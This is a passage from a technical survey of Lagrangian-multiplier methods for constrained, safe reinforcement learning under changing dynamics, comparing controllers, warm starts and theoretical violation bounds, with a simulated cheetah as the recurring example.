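Liu and colleagues tested the method on mathematical optimisation problems and on allocation and ranking tasks, not on reinforcement learning. On linear problems, the average violation late in training was 0.60 for dual ascent and 0.04 for the residual rule. Setting β = 1, so that the applied multiplier completely replaces the stored one, reduced violation slightly further but made the stored multiplier fluctuate about 200 times as much.

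They also tested smoothing on quadratic problems with heavy noise. A moving average of x cut the fluctuation of the residual by almost two thirds, but the share of late solutions within tolerance fell from 100% to 74% because the smoothed signal lagged. Their theory gives the same trade-off. If each new measurement has weight γ in the average, lowering γ shrinks the bound on the error from noise in proportion to γ, but the bound on the error from delay grows as 1/γ².

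An optional term adds the recent trend of the residual to the update of u. It gives no early warning when u is zero, because the residual also stays at zero until the cost crosses the limit.

### A multiplier for every state

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* replaces the single multiplier with a neural network that outputs a value λ(s) for each state s. The constraint is also stricter, since it allows no unsafe step at all. Let F(s) be the cost critic's prediction of the total future cost from s. The penalty on each state has strength λ(s) + ρF(s), so the second part responds as soon as the predicted cost rises, even if λ(s) lags behind. The program then trains the network to reproduce the target

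max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)).

Earlier methods adjusted the network's parameters by dual ascent, which the paper argues distorts the step, because changing a parameter to correct the multiplier in one state also changes it in others. Training towards an explicit target lets the program take several small steps until the network fits that target. The factor ρ grows when violations remain too large, up to a maximum, and never shrinks. In the paper's experiments, the method outperformed leading safe-learning algorithms in return and safety.

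The method can penalise an action before any harm occurs. If a car is heading for a hazard ten steps away, the critic may already predict a cost, and the penalty applies immediately. But after the dynamics change, the critic is out of date, and the algorithm trains it from a replay buffer. If the road turns icy, the critic will at first underestimate the cost of states that used to be safe.

Multipliers can also stay too high after a shift that makes the environment safer. The predicted cost F is never negative, so the target is never below the current λ(s). Apart from errors in the two networks, multipliers can rise but not fall. A state that was dangerous only for a damaged robot may therefore keep its high penalty after the repair.

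### A penalty that starts below the limit

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, whose method is called PCPO, does without a stored multiplier. It subtracts a penalty that grows as the cost approaches the limit from below. The slope of this penalty does the work of λ:

slope = 1/(τ|x|) if x ≤ −1/τ², and slope = τ otherwise.

With τ = 10 and a cost limit of 25, the slope is 0.01 at a cost of 15, 0.1 at 24, 1 at 24.9, and 10 from 24.99 upwards. PCPO uses the estimated excess cost of the policy it is about to adopt as x, so it also accounts for the expected effect of its next update.

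The multiplier does not lag because nothing has to accumulate. When repair raises the cheetah's λ* from 4 to 6, the policy only has to settle 0.017 below the limit instead of 0.025. The measurement delay and the policy lag remain.

Lowering τ makes the penalty act earlier but also reduces its maximum slope. At τ = 1, the slope at a cost of 15 is ten times higher than at τ = 10, but it can never exceed 1. If τ is below the new λ*, the violation becomes permanent, just as with a cap on λ. A high τ avoids this but makes the penalty almost a switch. At τ = 10, an error of 1 in the estimated cost can change the slope from 0.1 to 10.

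The tests covered four speed-limit tasks, with six runs each. PCPO's average final cost was below the limit in all four. On the cheetah task, where the limit was 450, PCPO reached a return of 3,747 with a cost of 432. TRPO with dual ascent reached a return of 3,303 with a cost of 515, and its results varied far more between runs. IPO, an older method with a similar barrier, exceeded the limit in three of the four tasks. The comparison did not include a PID controller, and none of the tests changed the dynamics.

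The PCPO paper also states that PCPO's advantage over Lagrangian methods in cumulative violation grows without bound as training continues. This can't be true in general for gross violation. If dual ascent settles, as in the toy model, its gross violation stays finite, and no method's advantage can exceed that total. The claim can be true for net violation, but it means little because a policy that stays slightly below the limit accumulates negative violation forever.

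### The limits of anticipation

These methods can respond to a rising cost before it reaches the limit if it starts below the limit and rises gradually. Suppose a damaged cheetah has a cost of 5 and a λ of zero. After repair, it slowly learns to use the regained leg, and its cost rises by 2 per update. Under ADRC with ω_o = 1 and the gains from the experiments, λ becomes positive at a cost of about 7, if smoothing does not delay it. Under the PID controller with its gains from the same experiments, λ becomes positive only at 24.8. If the cost instead jumps from 5 to 45 in one batch, neither controller raises λ before the violation. They also cannot act in advance when an agent is already at its limit, since any rise in cost is then a violation.

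A rule that computes λ from past data cannot anticipate a shift that those data give no sign of. If two training runs are identical until update 500, when a mechanic repairs the cheetah in only one of them, both produce the same data until then, so the rule gives the same λ in both. It cannot raise λ in advance for the run with the repair without also raising it for the other. The first batch after the repair comes from a policy trained for the old dynamics. If its cost is 45 and the batch contains 20 episodes, the robot exceeds its allowance by 400 speeding steps before the program can respond.

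A permanent safety margin can absorb some of this violation. Zhang and colleagues suggest a version of ADRC that aims for a cost slightly below d. But a margin large enough for a serious shift reduces return. In the invented example, if repair adds 20 to the cost, the damaged cheetah would have to keep its cost at 5 instead of 25. That would lower its best return from 1,700 to 1,589, even if the repair never came.

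To act earlier without such a margin, a controller needs information from outside the cost record, such as a maintenance schedule, a weather forecast or a sensor that measures the grip of the ground. In the experiments of Coursey and colleagues, shifts come at regular intervals, so a clock would be enough to predict when the next one comes, but the controller would still need information about whether to raise or lower λ.

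## Starting from a better multiplier

A controller that uses only past costs cannot raise λ before a shift. Once the shift is detected, however, the program can reset λ to a new value. By the accounting identity, the net violation under dual ascent is the distance from this starting value to the new λ*, divided by K_I. Halving the distance therefore halves the net violation, without the oscillation that a larger K_I can cause. A warm start begins from a value carried over, estimated or learned beforehand, rather than from zero.

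### Carrying over, resetting and estimating

When repairing the cheetah's leg raises λ* from 4 to 6, starting λ at an estimate of 5.5 gives a net violation of 50 at K_I = 0.01, compared with 200 for carrying over the old value and 600 for resetting λ to zero. When the leg breaks again and λ* falls back to 4, carrying over the value of 6 makes the agent too cautious at first and gives a net violation of −200. Resetting λ to zero instead leads to violations immediately, with a net violation of 400.

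Because λ cannot be negative, resetting it never produces a lower net violation than carrying it over, but a reset can save reward. Suppose the damage is so bad that λ* drops from 6 to zero. The excess cost cannot fall below −25, so a carried-over λ needs at least 24 updates to reach zero, during which the penalty serves no purpose.

Gross violation depends on the starting value in a less obvious way. In the toy model with K_I = 0.01, four starting values give these figures for the earlier rise of λ* from 1.5 to 3.5 and for the reverse fall:

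| Starting λ | λ* rises to 3.5 | λ* falls to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 452 | 187 |
| Old λ* | 284 | 84 |
| New λ* | 145 | 145 |
| New λ* plus 1 | 127 | 95 |

After a rise in λ*, starting from even a perfect estimate of the new value removes only about half of the gross violation, because the policy still has to adapt. Meanwhile the violations push λ past its target, to about 4.66, and the cost later dips below the limit. After a fall in λ*, starting from the perfect estimate is worse than starting from the old value. The cost starts below the limit, so λ drops from 1.5 to about 0.34 while the policy catches up, and the penalty is too weak when the cost reaches the limit. Starting slightly above the new λ* does fairly well in both cases but loses some reward.

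Holding λ at the new λ* until the policy has settled would prevent these swings. In the model, this reduces the gross violation to zero after a fall but raises it from 145 to 200 after a rise, because λ no longer climbs in response to the violations.

Carrying λ over also works without a detector for the shift. The alternatives need one, and a false alarm that resets λ to zero removes a penalty the agent still needs.

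One can estimate the new λ* from the first costs after a shift. A well-tuned proportional term already does this without a detector, so a PID controller includes a crude warm start.

### Learning a start from earlier problems

An environment that changes repeatedly provides more information, since each earlier phase has its own λ*. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) studied how to use such a record in planning problems where some decisions are yes or no, in *Provably Data-driven Lagrangian Relaxation for Mixed Integer Linear Programming*. For example, a delivery company may have to solve a slightly different routing problem every day. Lagrangian relaxation moves the constraints that link the routes into the objective, gives each constraint a multiplier, and adjusts the multipliers step by step.

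Their starting point is a classical bound on the number of steps, which grows with the squared distance

‖φ − λ*‖²,

where φ is the starting value. The single φ with the smallest average squared distance is the mean of λ* over all problems, and the natural estimate is the mean over the N problems solved so far. Its extra squared distance, compared with the true mean, shrinks in proportion to s/N, where s is the number of constraints. They prove that no method can do better than this rate in the worst case. If the program instead learns one set of multipliers and uses it without further adjustment, the best possible rate is s/√N. The two rates measure different losses (squared distance in one case and the quality of the resulting bound in the other), but they suggest that a good start takes fewer examples to learn than a good final answer.

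If a cheetah's λ* alternates between 4 and 6, starting every phase at the mean of 5 gives a squared distance of 1, compared with 4 for carrying over the old value. The net violation is 100 after each repair and −100 after each breakdown. A designer who cares only about violations would do better to start every phase at 6. The squared distance is the same whether the start is too low or too high by the same amount, which makes sense for computing time but not for safety.

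The analogy is also limited because Lagrangian relaxation solves the remaining problem exactly at every step, so there is no policy lag. Any constraint violations along the way occur only in the calculation, whereas a robot violates constraints in its environment as it learns.

A mean also leaves out any information the program has about the current phase. *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression* (2025) predicts the multipliers for a wireless network from its configuration. The method builds on the design of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, in which the policy takes λ as an input and λ keeps changing during operation. After training this policy, the program runs the multiplier updates on many example networks and averages λ over time to estimate λ* for each. It then trains a second model to predict these averages from the configuration, and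 uses the prediction as the initial λ for a new network. For the cheetah, the corresponding input would be which leg is missing.

Earlier versions of this design start λ at zero. *Learning to Slice Wi-Fi Networks* (2024), which divides a Wi-Fi network's capacity among services, acknowledges that the system therefore follows a suboptimal policy until the multipliers are close to their best values. There is almost no policy lag, though, because behaviour changes as soon as λ does.

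This advantage is greatest when only the cost limit changes. The best policy for a given λ does not depend on the limit, as the Wi-Fi paper points out, so an agent that has learned to act well at every λ needs only a new λ. A dynamics shift also changes the best policy at each λ. A correct prediction of λ* then helps only if the policy was trained on similar dynamics and can identify the current dynamics.

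### An offline multiplier that did not transfer

A stored multiplier can be a very bad starting value. In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained agents first offline, on a fixed set of recorded experience, and then online, in the environment. In BallCircle, a task in which a ball earns reward by circling within a permitted zone, the offline multiplier was about 1,500, while online training needed only about 0.65.

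The training objective changed between the two stages, while the environment's dynamics stayed the same. Offline algorithms add terms that discourage actions missing from the recorded data, and their multiplier balances reward and cost with those terms present.

With plain dual ascent, a multiplier carried over at 1,500 could not have fallen to 0.65 within the 500 updates of a BallCircle run. The experiments used a cost limit of 20 and a multiplier step size of 0.0001, so λ could fall by at most 0.002 per update, and the descent would take about 750,000 updates. Starting from zero is better but still slow, since reaching 0.65 requires a net violation of 6,500, or an average cost 13 above the limit over all 500 updates.

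Using dual ascent, Chen and colleagues compared starting the multiplier at zero with starting it at a good value found by trial and error, 0.65 in BallCircle and 0.5 in a running task called CarRun. Starting at the good value kept the cost under control, while starting at zero led to substantial violations and slower learning.

Chen and colleagues had already corrected these agents' critics in a step they call value pre-alignment. Before online training, the program keeps the policy fixed and retrains both critics on the recorded data without the offline penalties. They then measured how well each critic ranked actions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation to the true one. On recorded actions in BallCircle, the reward critic's score rose from −0.39 to 0.83 and the cost critic's from 0.17 to 0.83. On randomly chosen starting actions, the corrected critics scored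 lower, at 0.57 for reward and 0.36 for cost.

An appendix reports a test without this correction. With dual ascent and a well-chosen starting λ, the agent did better than when λ started at zero, but still much worse than with the full method. This was largely because the critics predicted high costs for unfamiliar actions, which no choice of λ can correct. The agent therefore stayed close to its recorded behaviour and left much of its cost allowance unused. After a dynamics shift, critics trained on the old environment could similarly limit the benefit of a good starting λ, although their errors might lead to violations instead of caution.

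The full method, Marvel, combines corrected critics with a PID controller with adaptive gains. In BallCircle, it finished with a return of 603.9 and a cost of 19.8, while an agent that just continued training from the offline policy and critics finished with a return of 176.6 and a cost of 18.5. On the cheetah task, the simpler approach had a cost of 180.5 after 800 updates, nine times the limit, while Marvel's was 19.2. These results are averages over five runs. On AntRun, however, online training with Marvel improved reward and cost only slightly.

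### Gains that adapt to recent costs

Finding the right λ by trial and error defeats the purpose of a warm start, and Chen and colleagues know of no theory that predicts it reliably. Their controller therefore tries to move λ quickly from a poor start. It follows the PID rule of Stooke and colleagues, with a smoothed proportional term, and changes the gains at each update:

K_P ← K_P · (1 + α(c̄ − d)/c̄)

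K_I ← K_I · (1 + β(c̄ − d)/c̄)

K_D ← K_D · (1 + γσ/c̄)

Here c̄ is the average and σ the standard deviation of recent smoothed costs. The coefficients α, β and γ are all 0.05, and each gain must stay between a tenth and ten times its initial value. A cost above the limit strengthens the proportional and integral terms, and a cost below it weakens them. Fluctuating costs strengthen the derivative term.

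The gains can fall much faster than they can rise. With d = 20 and an average cost of 80, K_P and K_I grow by 3.75% per update and take 63 updates to increase tenfold. At an average cost of 1, the formula multiplies them by 0.05, so they reach their lower bound in a single update. They then need at least 48 updates to return to their initial values, because they can grow by at most 5% per update. This could be harmful after a repair, because if the damaged robot has spent a long time far below its limit, the gains will be at their lowest when λ* rises.

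K_D has the opposite problem. No term in its formula can lower it, so after enough fluctuation it stays at its upper bound. Chen and colleagues suggest studying resets of K_D at the start of each new phase of the environment, but did not test any.

The controllers with fixed and adaptive gains both started with corrected critics. With fixed gains, the average cost was close to the limit, but the cost fluctuated strongly and often went far above it. Adaptive gains reduced the fluctuations. Dual ascent with corrected critics took much longer to bring the cost down, and adaptive gains without corrected critics did little better than continuing from the offline agent. Values of α, β and γ between 0.01 and 0.5 led to similar final results.

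λ's contribution to the reported gains is somewhat uncertain. K_P starts at 0.0001 and K_I at 0.00001. Even if both were ten times larger, λ would need more than 80 updates to rise from zero to 0.65 with the cost about 70 above the limit, yet Marvel came close to its best performance in BallCircle within 20. Either λ started well above zero, which the algorithm allows, or the corrected critics and the offline policy produced most of the early improvement.

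*Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (2020) also adapts how fast λ changes instead of its starting value. It multiplies λ's step size by exp(α_λ) and learns α_λ during training. In one experiment, early violations raised α_λ, so λ moved faster. In another, no policy could meet the limit, and the step size shrank almost to zero while the agent still earned a reasonable return.

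This protects against windup, but it could delay recovery after a shift. The gradient that adjusts α_λ contains the same exponential factor, so α_λ hardly changes once the step size is close to zero. If new dynamics then make the limit attainable, λ may remain stuck at its old value for a long time.

### A live multiplier on a frozen policy

In most of these methods, a new λ takes effect only after the policy has trained with it. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) instead apply λ directly to the choice of action. Their agent is a transformer, a neural network that reads sequences, and its input is its history of states, actions, rewards and costs. Its parameters are fixed after training, but the growing history lets it adapt to a new task. It learned to do this by imitating a teacher that first searches for a hidden task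 and then exploits what it has found.

Their addition, A-Lag, includes a small extra output that predicts the immediate cost ĉ(a) of each action a. The agent then chooses actions with probabilities

π_λ(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(−λĉ(a)),

where π is the frozen policy. If two actions are equally likely under π and their predicted costs are 0 and 0.2, then at λ = 10 the agent picks the cheaper one 88% of the time. Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a fixed history, the expected predicted cost falls as λ rises, at a rate equal to the variance of ĉ(a). Where all actions have the same predicted cost, λ has no effect.

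After each episode, the program takes a dual ascent step, with the episode's budget as the cost limit, and keeps λ between zero and a maximum λ_max. The steps are large. In the Ant task, where a four-legged robot must obey a hidden speed limit, a single episode that exceeds its budget by 15 raises λ from zero to its maximum of 30. One noisy episode can therefore change the agent's behaviour considerably.

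Every deployment starts at λ = 0, so the first episode always runs without this penalty. The frozen policy receives the remaining budget as an input and may already respect it, in which case zero is the right value. If it doesn't, a λ from earlier deployments might be a better start, but the program discards it. On the training tasks, λ peaked at an average of 25% to 46% of its maximum allowed value and then slowly declined. In most environments, the peak came within the first three episodes.

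In all five environments, both the share of episodes over budget and the average excess fell after the first episode. This is not evidence for the multiplier alone, because the growing history also helps the agent adapt. In the two speed-limit tasks, the cost of a similar agent without a multiplier also dropped sharply after the first episode. A fairer test uses the same trained network with λ fixed at zero. The excess cost in this table is the average amount by which an episode exceeds its budget, counting episodes within budget as zero:

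| Environment | Violation rate, λ = 0 | Violation rate, A-Lag | Excess cost, λ = 0 | Excess cost, A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| PointGoal | 0.139 | 0.137 | 4.24 | 3.88 |
| CarGoal | 0.201 | 0.164 | 5.72 | 3.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.182 | 0.158 | 2.20 | 1.99 |
| Ant | 0.210 | 0.184 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

The multiplier lowered the violation rate in every environment, though the change in PointGoal is too small to mean much. In Ant, violations became less frequent but larger. Dividing excess cost by violation rate gives an average excess of about 7 per over-budget episode without the multiplier and about 12 with it. The rise in Ant's average cost came mostly from one of three training runs, so it may be partly chance. Another possible cause is that the agent predicts only immediate cost, and an action with a low immediate cost can lead to a faster or less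 stable gait that causes higher costs later.

Kwon and colleagues also tried keeping λ at a constant value chosen on the training tasks. In Ant, this gave a violation rate of 0.174 and an excess cost of 1.78, both lower than with the adaptive multiplier. In the other four environments, the adaptive multiplier gave the lower excess cost. They did not test starting λ at the value chosen on the training tasks and adapting it from there.

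A-Lag removes the wait for policy training, but it was not tested on changes in the robot's dynamics. The test tasks differ from the training tasks in the hidden speed limit or in the positions of goals and obstacles. After a dynamics shift, the cost predictions could also be wrong, and the program does not retrain them.

### Solving for the multiplier on each new task

Safe meta-learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly and safely to the next. Most methods found in this area learn a good starting policy rather than a good starting λ. *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) learns the initial policy and the learning rate, and trains on each task without a multiplier. *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming* (2023) learns an initial policy, which the agent then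 adapts by solving a constrained optimisation problem at each update.

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, compute new multipliers for every task. They start from a shared policy π_φ and estimate two quantities for each action in the new task: its advantage A, which is how much more reward it brings than the policy's average action, and the corresponding cost advantage A_c. With a single constraint, the adapted policy is

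π(a|s) ∝ exp(f_φ(s, a) + (A(s, a) − u*A_c(s, a))/η),

where f_φ represents the preferences of the shared policy, u* is the multiplier and η controls how far the policy moves. The program finds u* by repeated multiplier updates on the estimated advantages, before the new policy acts. Multiplier lag then costs computing time instead of violations. What remains is the risk that the estimates are wrong, and they need data from the new environment.

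According to the paper's theory, if the shared policy meets the limit, every adapted policy does too. Meta-training therefore requires the shared policy to be safe on all tasks in the training distribution. This makes the starting policy cautious, much as a permanent margin would. Relaxing the requirement improves the guaranteed return but allows violations up to a bound that grows with the variety of tasks. The bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 10,000, so the bound is informative only if the tasks are very similar.

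Xu and Zhu tested the method on six simulated tasks, including HalfCheetah. Kwon and colleagues also tested it in a preliminary study with a different protocol. There, the method kept the average cost near 2.5 on the speed-limit tasks, but its return stayed flat from episode to episode. For a robot that loses or regains a leg, the guarantee would apply only if training had included similar damage and the shared policy was safe both with and without the leg.

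## What theory guarantees when dynamics vary

The main guarantees for constrained agents in a changing environment limit net violation over a whole run, not the violation after any one shift. Stronger guarantees, which limit gross violation or cover the final policy, assume that the transition probabilities stay fixed.

### Variation budgets and dynamic regret

Theory can guarantee little if the environment can change without limit. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2009 result that if an adversary chooses the costs in every round, no algorithm can make both its lost reward and its violation grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Lost reward here is measured against the best fixed policy that meets the limit on average. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions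 and Losses* (2026) cites a proof that changing transitions make learning computationally hard even without a constraint and even for a learner with full information.

Theorists therefore assume a variation budget B, which caps the total change over the run. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, compare each episode with the next. At every time step they take the largest change in reward, in cost and in transition probabilities for any state and action, and add up all these changes. Suppose a shift changes an action's probabilities of leading to two states from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. The differences add up to 0.6. If no other action changes more and an episode has 10 steps, the shift uses 6 units of budget. A steady drift between the same two endpoints over 100 episodes also uses 6 units.

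Dynamic regret is the total return the agent loses compared with the best permitted policy for each episode, which may change between episodes. In the invented cheetah example, the best return within the limit is 1,700 before the repair and 2,300 after it. An agent that still earns 1,700 after the repair adds 600 to its regret each episode. An agent whose λ is stuck at 4 earns 2,450 by speeding, so its regret is negative. A bound on regret therefore isn't evidence that an agent is safe unless its violations are also bounded.

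### A primal-dual algorithm with restarts

The proofs are harder even when only the rewards change. In *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) note that the usual argument from strong duality (the zero duality gap that Paternain and colleagues proved) does not carry over directly. In *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, Ding and Lavaei (2023) let rewards, costs and transitions all change.

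In each episode, their algorithm shifts the policy towards actions with a high estimated penalised return, runs the policy, updates λ and re-estimates the values. The estimates include a bonus for rarely tried actions, to encourage exploration. Written for costs, the multiplier update is

λ ← λ + η(x − ξλ),

where x is the estimated excess cost and the program keeps λ between zero and a maximum χ. With ξ = 0, this is dual ascent with a cap, and η is the integral gain.

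The algorithm resets the policy to choosing actions uniformly at random every L episodes and discards the data behind its estimates every W episodes, but it carries λ over through both resets.

The proof requires one of two kinds of prior knowledge. The first is a margin γ such that, in every episode, some policy stays at least γ below the limit. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1 and an episode has H steps, λ* is then at most H/γ, and Ding and Lavaei set the cap to twice that. A cheetah that stands still has a cost of 0, so with a limit of 25, γ is 25. For H = 1,000 and rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1, λ* is at most 40 and the cap is 80. This is a principled way to cap λ against windup, but only if γ is known for all future dynamics.

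Alternatively, the designer may know how much the costs and transitions will change between one restart and the next. Ding and Lavaei suggest that demand forecasts could supply this knowledge in energy systems. Some policy must still meet the limit, but it needs no margin. Without a margin, λ* may have no upper bound, so they remove the cap and use a positive ξ to keep λ from growing too large. As a side effect, a small violation remains if λ settles above zero, because x must then equal ξλ. They make ξ smaller for longer runs.

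### What a restart resets

Wei and colleagues use a virtual queue Z, which is a running total of past shortfalls. Z divided by a constant serves as the multiplier. Their algorithm divides the run into frames. At the end of each frame, it resets the visit counts and value estimates but keeps Z and updates it with the frame's average excess. The proof relies on keeping Z because it bounds the total violation by adding up the changes in Z from frame to frame, much as the accounting identity does for λ.

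Their second algorithm, for an unknown budget, does reset the queue. It tries different guesses of B and starts a new copy of the first algorithm for each trial, with Z = 0. In a run of a billion episodes, each trial lasts 100,000 episodes, so the penalty returns to zero about 10,000 times, whether or not the environment has changed.

Both algorithms aim for a cost slightly below the limit, which offsets the violations in the net total. The guarantee of zero net violation holds only for very long runs. The first algorithm's theorem requires more than 10⁵⁰ episodes for a problem with five states, five actions, five steps per episode, a budget of 1 and a feasibility margin of 1. Far fewer may be enough in practice. Wei and colleagues compared the first algorithm with two other methods in a grid-world simulation, and only the first algorithm met its constraint while the environment changed.

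The table shows how the bounds grow with the number of episodes M for tabular problems, which have finitely many states and actions. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem. In Ding and Lavaei's bounds, B also includes the total change in the best policy.

| Algorithm | Known beforehand | Dynamic regret | Net violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei | Budgets, margin γ | M^(2/3) · B^(1/3) / γ | M^(2/3) · B^(1/3) / γ |
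| Ding and Lavaei | Budgets, including those between restarts | from M^(2/3) · B^(1/3) to M^(3/4) · B^(1/3) | from M^(5/6) · B^(1/3) to M^(3/4) · B^(1/3) |
| Wei and colleagues, first | Budget | M^(4/5) · B^(1/3) | Zero for large M |
| Wei and colleagues, second | Margin, but not the budget | M^(8/9) · B^(1/3) | Zero for large M |

The algorithm in the second row has a setting that trades regret against violation. For problems that are linear in known features, Ding and Lavaei's bounds grow as M^(3/4) under either assumption.

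Scheduled restarts are wasteful if shifts are rare. With a million episodes, a budget of 8 and a known γ, Ding and Lavaei's formula gives L = 2,500. The agent therefore goes back to random actions 400 times, even if the dynamics shift only once. In *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025) criticise an earlier algorithm for restarting at fixed times and discarding everything it has learned. Their partial, adaptive and selective restarts reduced dynamic regret by up to 91% in problems without a cost limit.

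Other methods restart only when they detect a change. In *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines (2023) prove near-optimal bounds on false alarms and detection delay. *DARLING* (2026) uses two tests to trigger restarts in linear problems. Both analyses concern regret, so neither covers what to do with λ after an alarm. Ding and Lavaei leave detection in constrained problems to future work.

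### One abrupt shift

Suppose the dynamics shift once in M = 1,000,000 episodes and λ* rises by 2. Ding and Lavaei set η to 1/√M, which is 0.001 here. With accurate estimates and ξ = 0, the accounting identity gives a net violation of 2,000. Their bound grows as M^(2/3), which is 10,000 before the other factors, so the violation from multiplier lag is well within it. But the bound does not distinguish between 100 episodes at 20 above the limit and 1,000 episodes at 2 above it. It also allows the whole violation to occur in the episodes just after the shift.

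The other factors can also make the bound uninformative. With five states, five actions, 10 steps per episode, γ = 1, B = 1 and a million episodes, the bound is about 15.8 million, even without constants and logarithms, while the largest possible violation is 10 million.

If shifts recur at regular intervals, as in the cheetah experiments of Coursey and colleagues, the budget B grows in proportion to M. M^(2/3) · B^(1/3) then does too, so the theorem no longer implies that the average violation shrinks. The bounds are most useful when shifts become rarer or smaller relative to the length of the run.

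Because these bounds concern net violation, they also allow large swings. If a cheetah with a limit of 25 has costs of

45, 5, 45, 5, …

its excess alternates between +20 and −20. After 1,000 episodes the net violation is zero and the gross violation is 10,000. Ding and Lavaei defend the net measure with the example of supply and demand, which only have to balance in the long run.

### Bounds on gross violation

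Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, observed such swings in a simulated problem with five states, five actions and five steps. The standard primal-dual method kept violating its constraint for as long as they ran it. A larger step size made the oscillations faster but no smaller.

Their remedy adds two terms to the Lagrangian. The first, entropy regularisation, is a bonus for random behaviour. It gives the objective curvature in the frequencies of states and actions, which supplies the friction that the spring analogy lacked there. The second term pulls λ towards zero, like ξ in Ding and Lavaei's update. Müller and colleagues prove that gross violation grows at most as K^0.93 over K episodes. For a million episodes, ignoring constants, that bound is about 380,000, or 0.38 per episode. The bound per episode falls as K grows, but very slowly.

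Later methods have much better rates. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) achieves regret and constraint violation on the order of √T over T episodes with a multiplier that takes only two values. The multiplier is zero if the estimated cost is within the limit and (H + 1)/ρ otherwise, where ρ is the largest margin by which any policy can meet the limit. Because it doesn't accumulate past violations, it can go from zero to its maximum in one update. However, the policy algorithm has to handle a penalty that switches on and off, and the designer has to know ρ.

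*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives an algorithm whose gross violation stays almost constant however long it runs. The algorithm tightens the limit by a margin that starts large and shrinks no faster than the remaining errors. Its regret bound is higher, at T^(5/6). This schedule would be a weakness after a late shift, because most of the margin would be gone by then.

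All three results assume fixed dynamics. The algorithms estimate transition probabilities from every visit since the start. If an agent has tried an action 10,000 times before a shift, it needs another 10,000 tries to move the estimate halfway to the new value. The estimated cost can therefore stay below the limit long after the true cost has risen. During that time, even a multiplier that can jump would stay at zero.

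Some bounds on gross violation allow the costs to change, but not the transitions. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*, prove a √K bound for costs that an adversary chooses. They avoid the impossibility result by comparing the agent with a policy that is safe in every episode, not just on average. Their multiplier can only rise, but the penalty applies only above the limit, so a high multiplier does not by itself make the agent overcautious. The agent must see the cost of every state and action after each episode.

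Stradi and colleagues prove a bound of √T + C for changing rewards and costs, where C adds up how far each episode's rewards or costs lie from a fixed reference. Unlike a variation budget, C depends on how long a change lasts. If the costs change permanently halfway through the run, C grows in proportion to T, and the bound on the average violation no longer shrinks toward zero as T grows. A dynamics shift does not change the reward and cost functions, so C would be zero, but the theorem does not apply because it requires fixed transitions.

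### Convergence of the final policy

Classical proofs often concern a mixture policy, which picks one of the agent's past policies at random for each deployment, and half of those policies might break the limit. Last-iterate convergence is the stronger property that the agent's latest policy approaches the best permitted one.

Müller and colleagues prove this for their regularised method, which needs on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ updates to reach accuracy ε. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to 1/ε^3.5 policy updates, with one policy update per multiplier update. With k policy updates per multiplier update, the exponent is 2 + 3/2ᵏ, so it approaches 2 as the policy settles more fully between changes in λ. These results assume that the agent can evaluate its policies exactly. For an agent that has to explore, *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online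 Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) lowers the number of episodes in the tabular case from order 1/ε¹⁴ to order 1/ε⁶, which is a million episodes at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants.

All of these theorems assume a single fixed environment, but one could treat a shift as a new start. Müller and colleagues show that a combined distance of the policy and λ from their targets shrinks by a factor of (1 − ητ) per update, apart from a small remaining error, where η is the step size and τ is the regularisation strength. This should limit how long the agent takes to recover after a single shift, which a variation budget cannot do. However, the proof sets η in proportion to ε⁶ and τ in proportion to ε², so at ε = 0.1 recovery takes on the order of 100 million updates. The proof also requires exact values under the new dynamics.

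### Which assumptions fail for deep agents

The tabular assumption fails for the cheetah. Dividing each of its 17 readings into only 10 levels would give 10¹⁷ states, and the agent would visit almost none of them twice. Linear models avoid counting states but need suitable features in advance, whereas a deep network learns its features during training. Lu and colleagues also require the error from imperfect features to be at most about ε⁴, or 0.0001 at ε = 0.1.

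Tran and colleagues allow more general function classes. Their critic may underestimate the penalised return only as much as its next-step predictions imply, and its total error must stay within a bound. Just after the dynamics change, a critic trained on the old dynamics can break both conditions.

It is more realistic to assume that a strictly safe policy exists, since the cheetah always has one, although the drone in a storm does not. The assumption of known budgets is the least realistic. An engineer may be able to guess how many times a robot will break down, but Ding and Lavaei's budget also includes the change in the best policy, and calculating that would require solving the problem for each kind of damage beforehand.

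## What experiments with changed dynamics show about the cause

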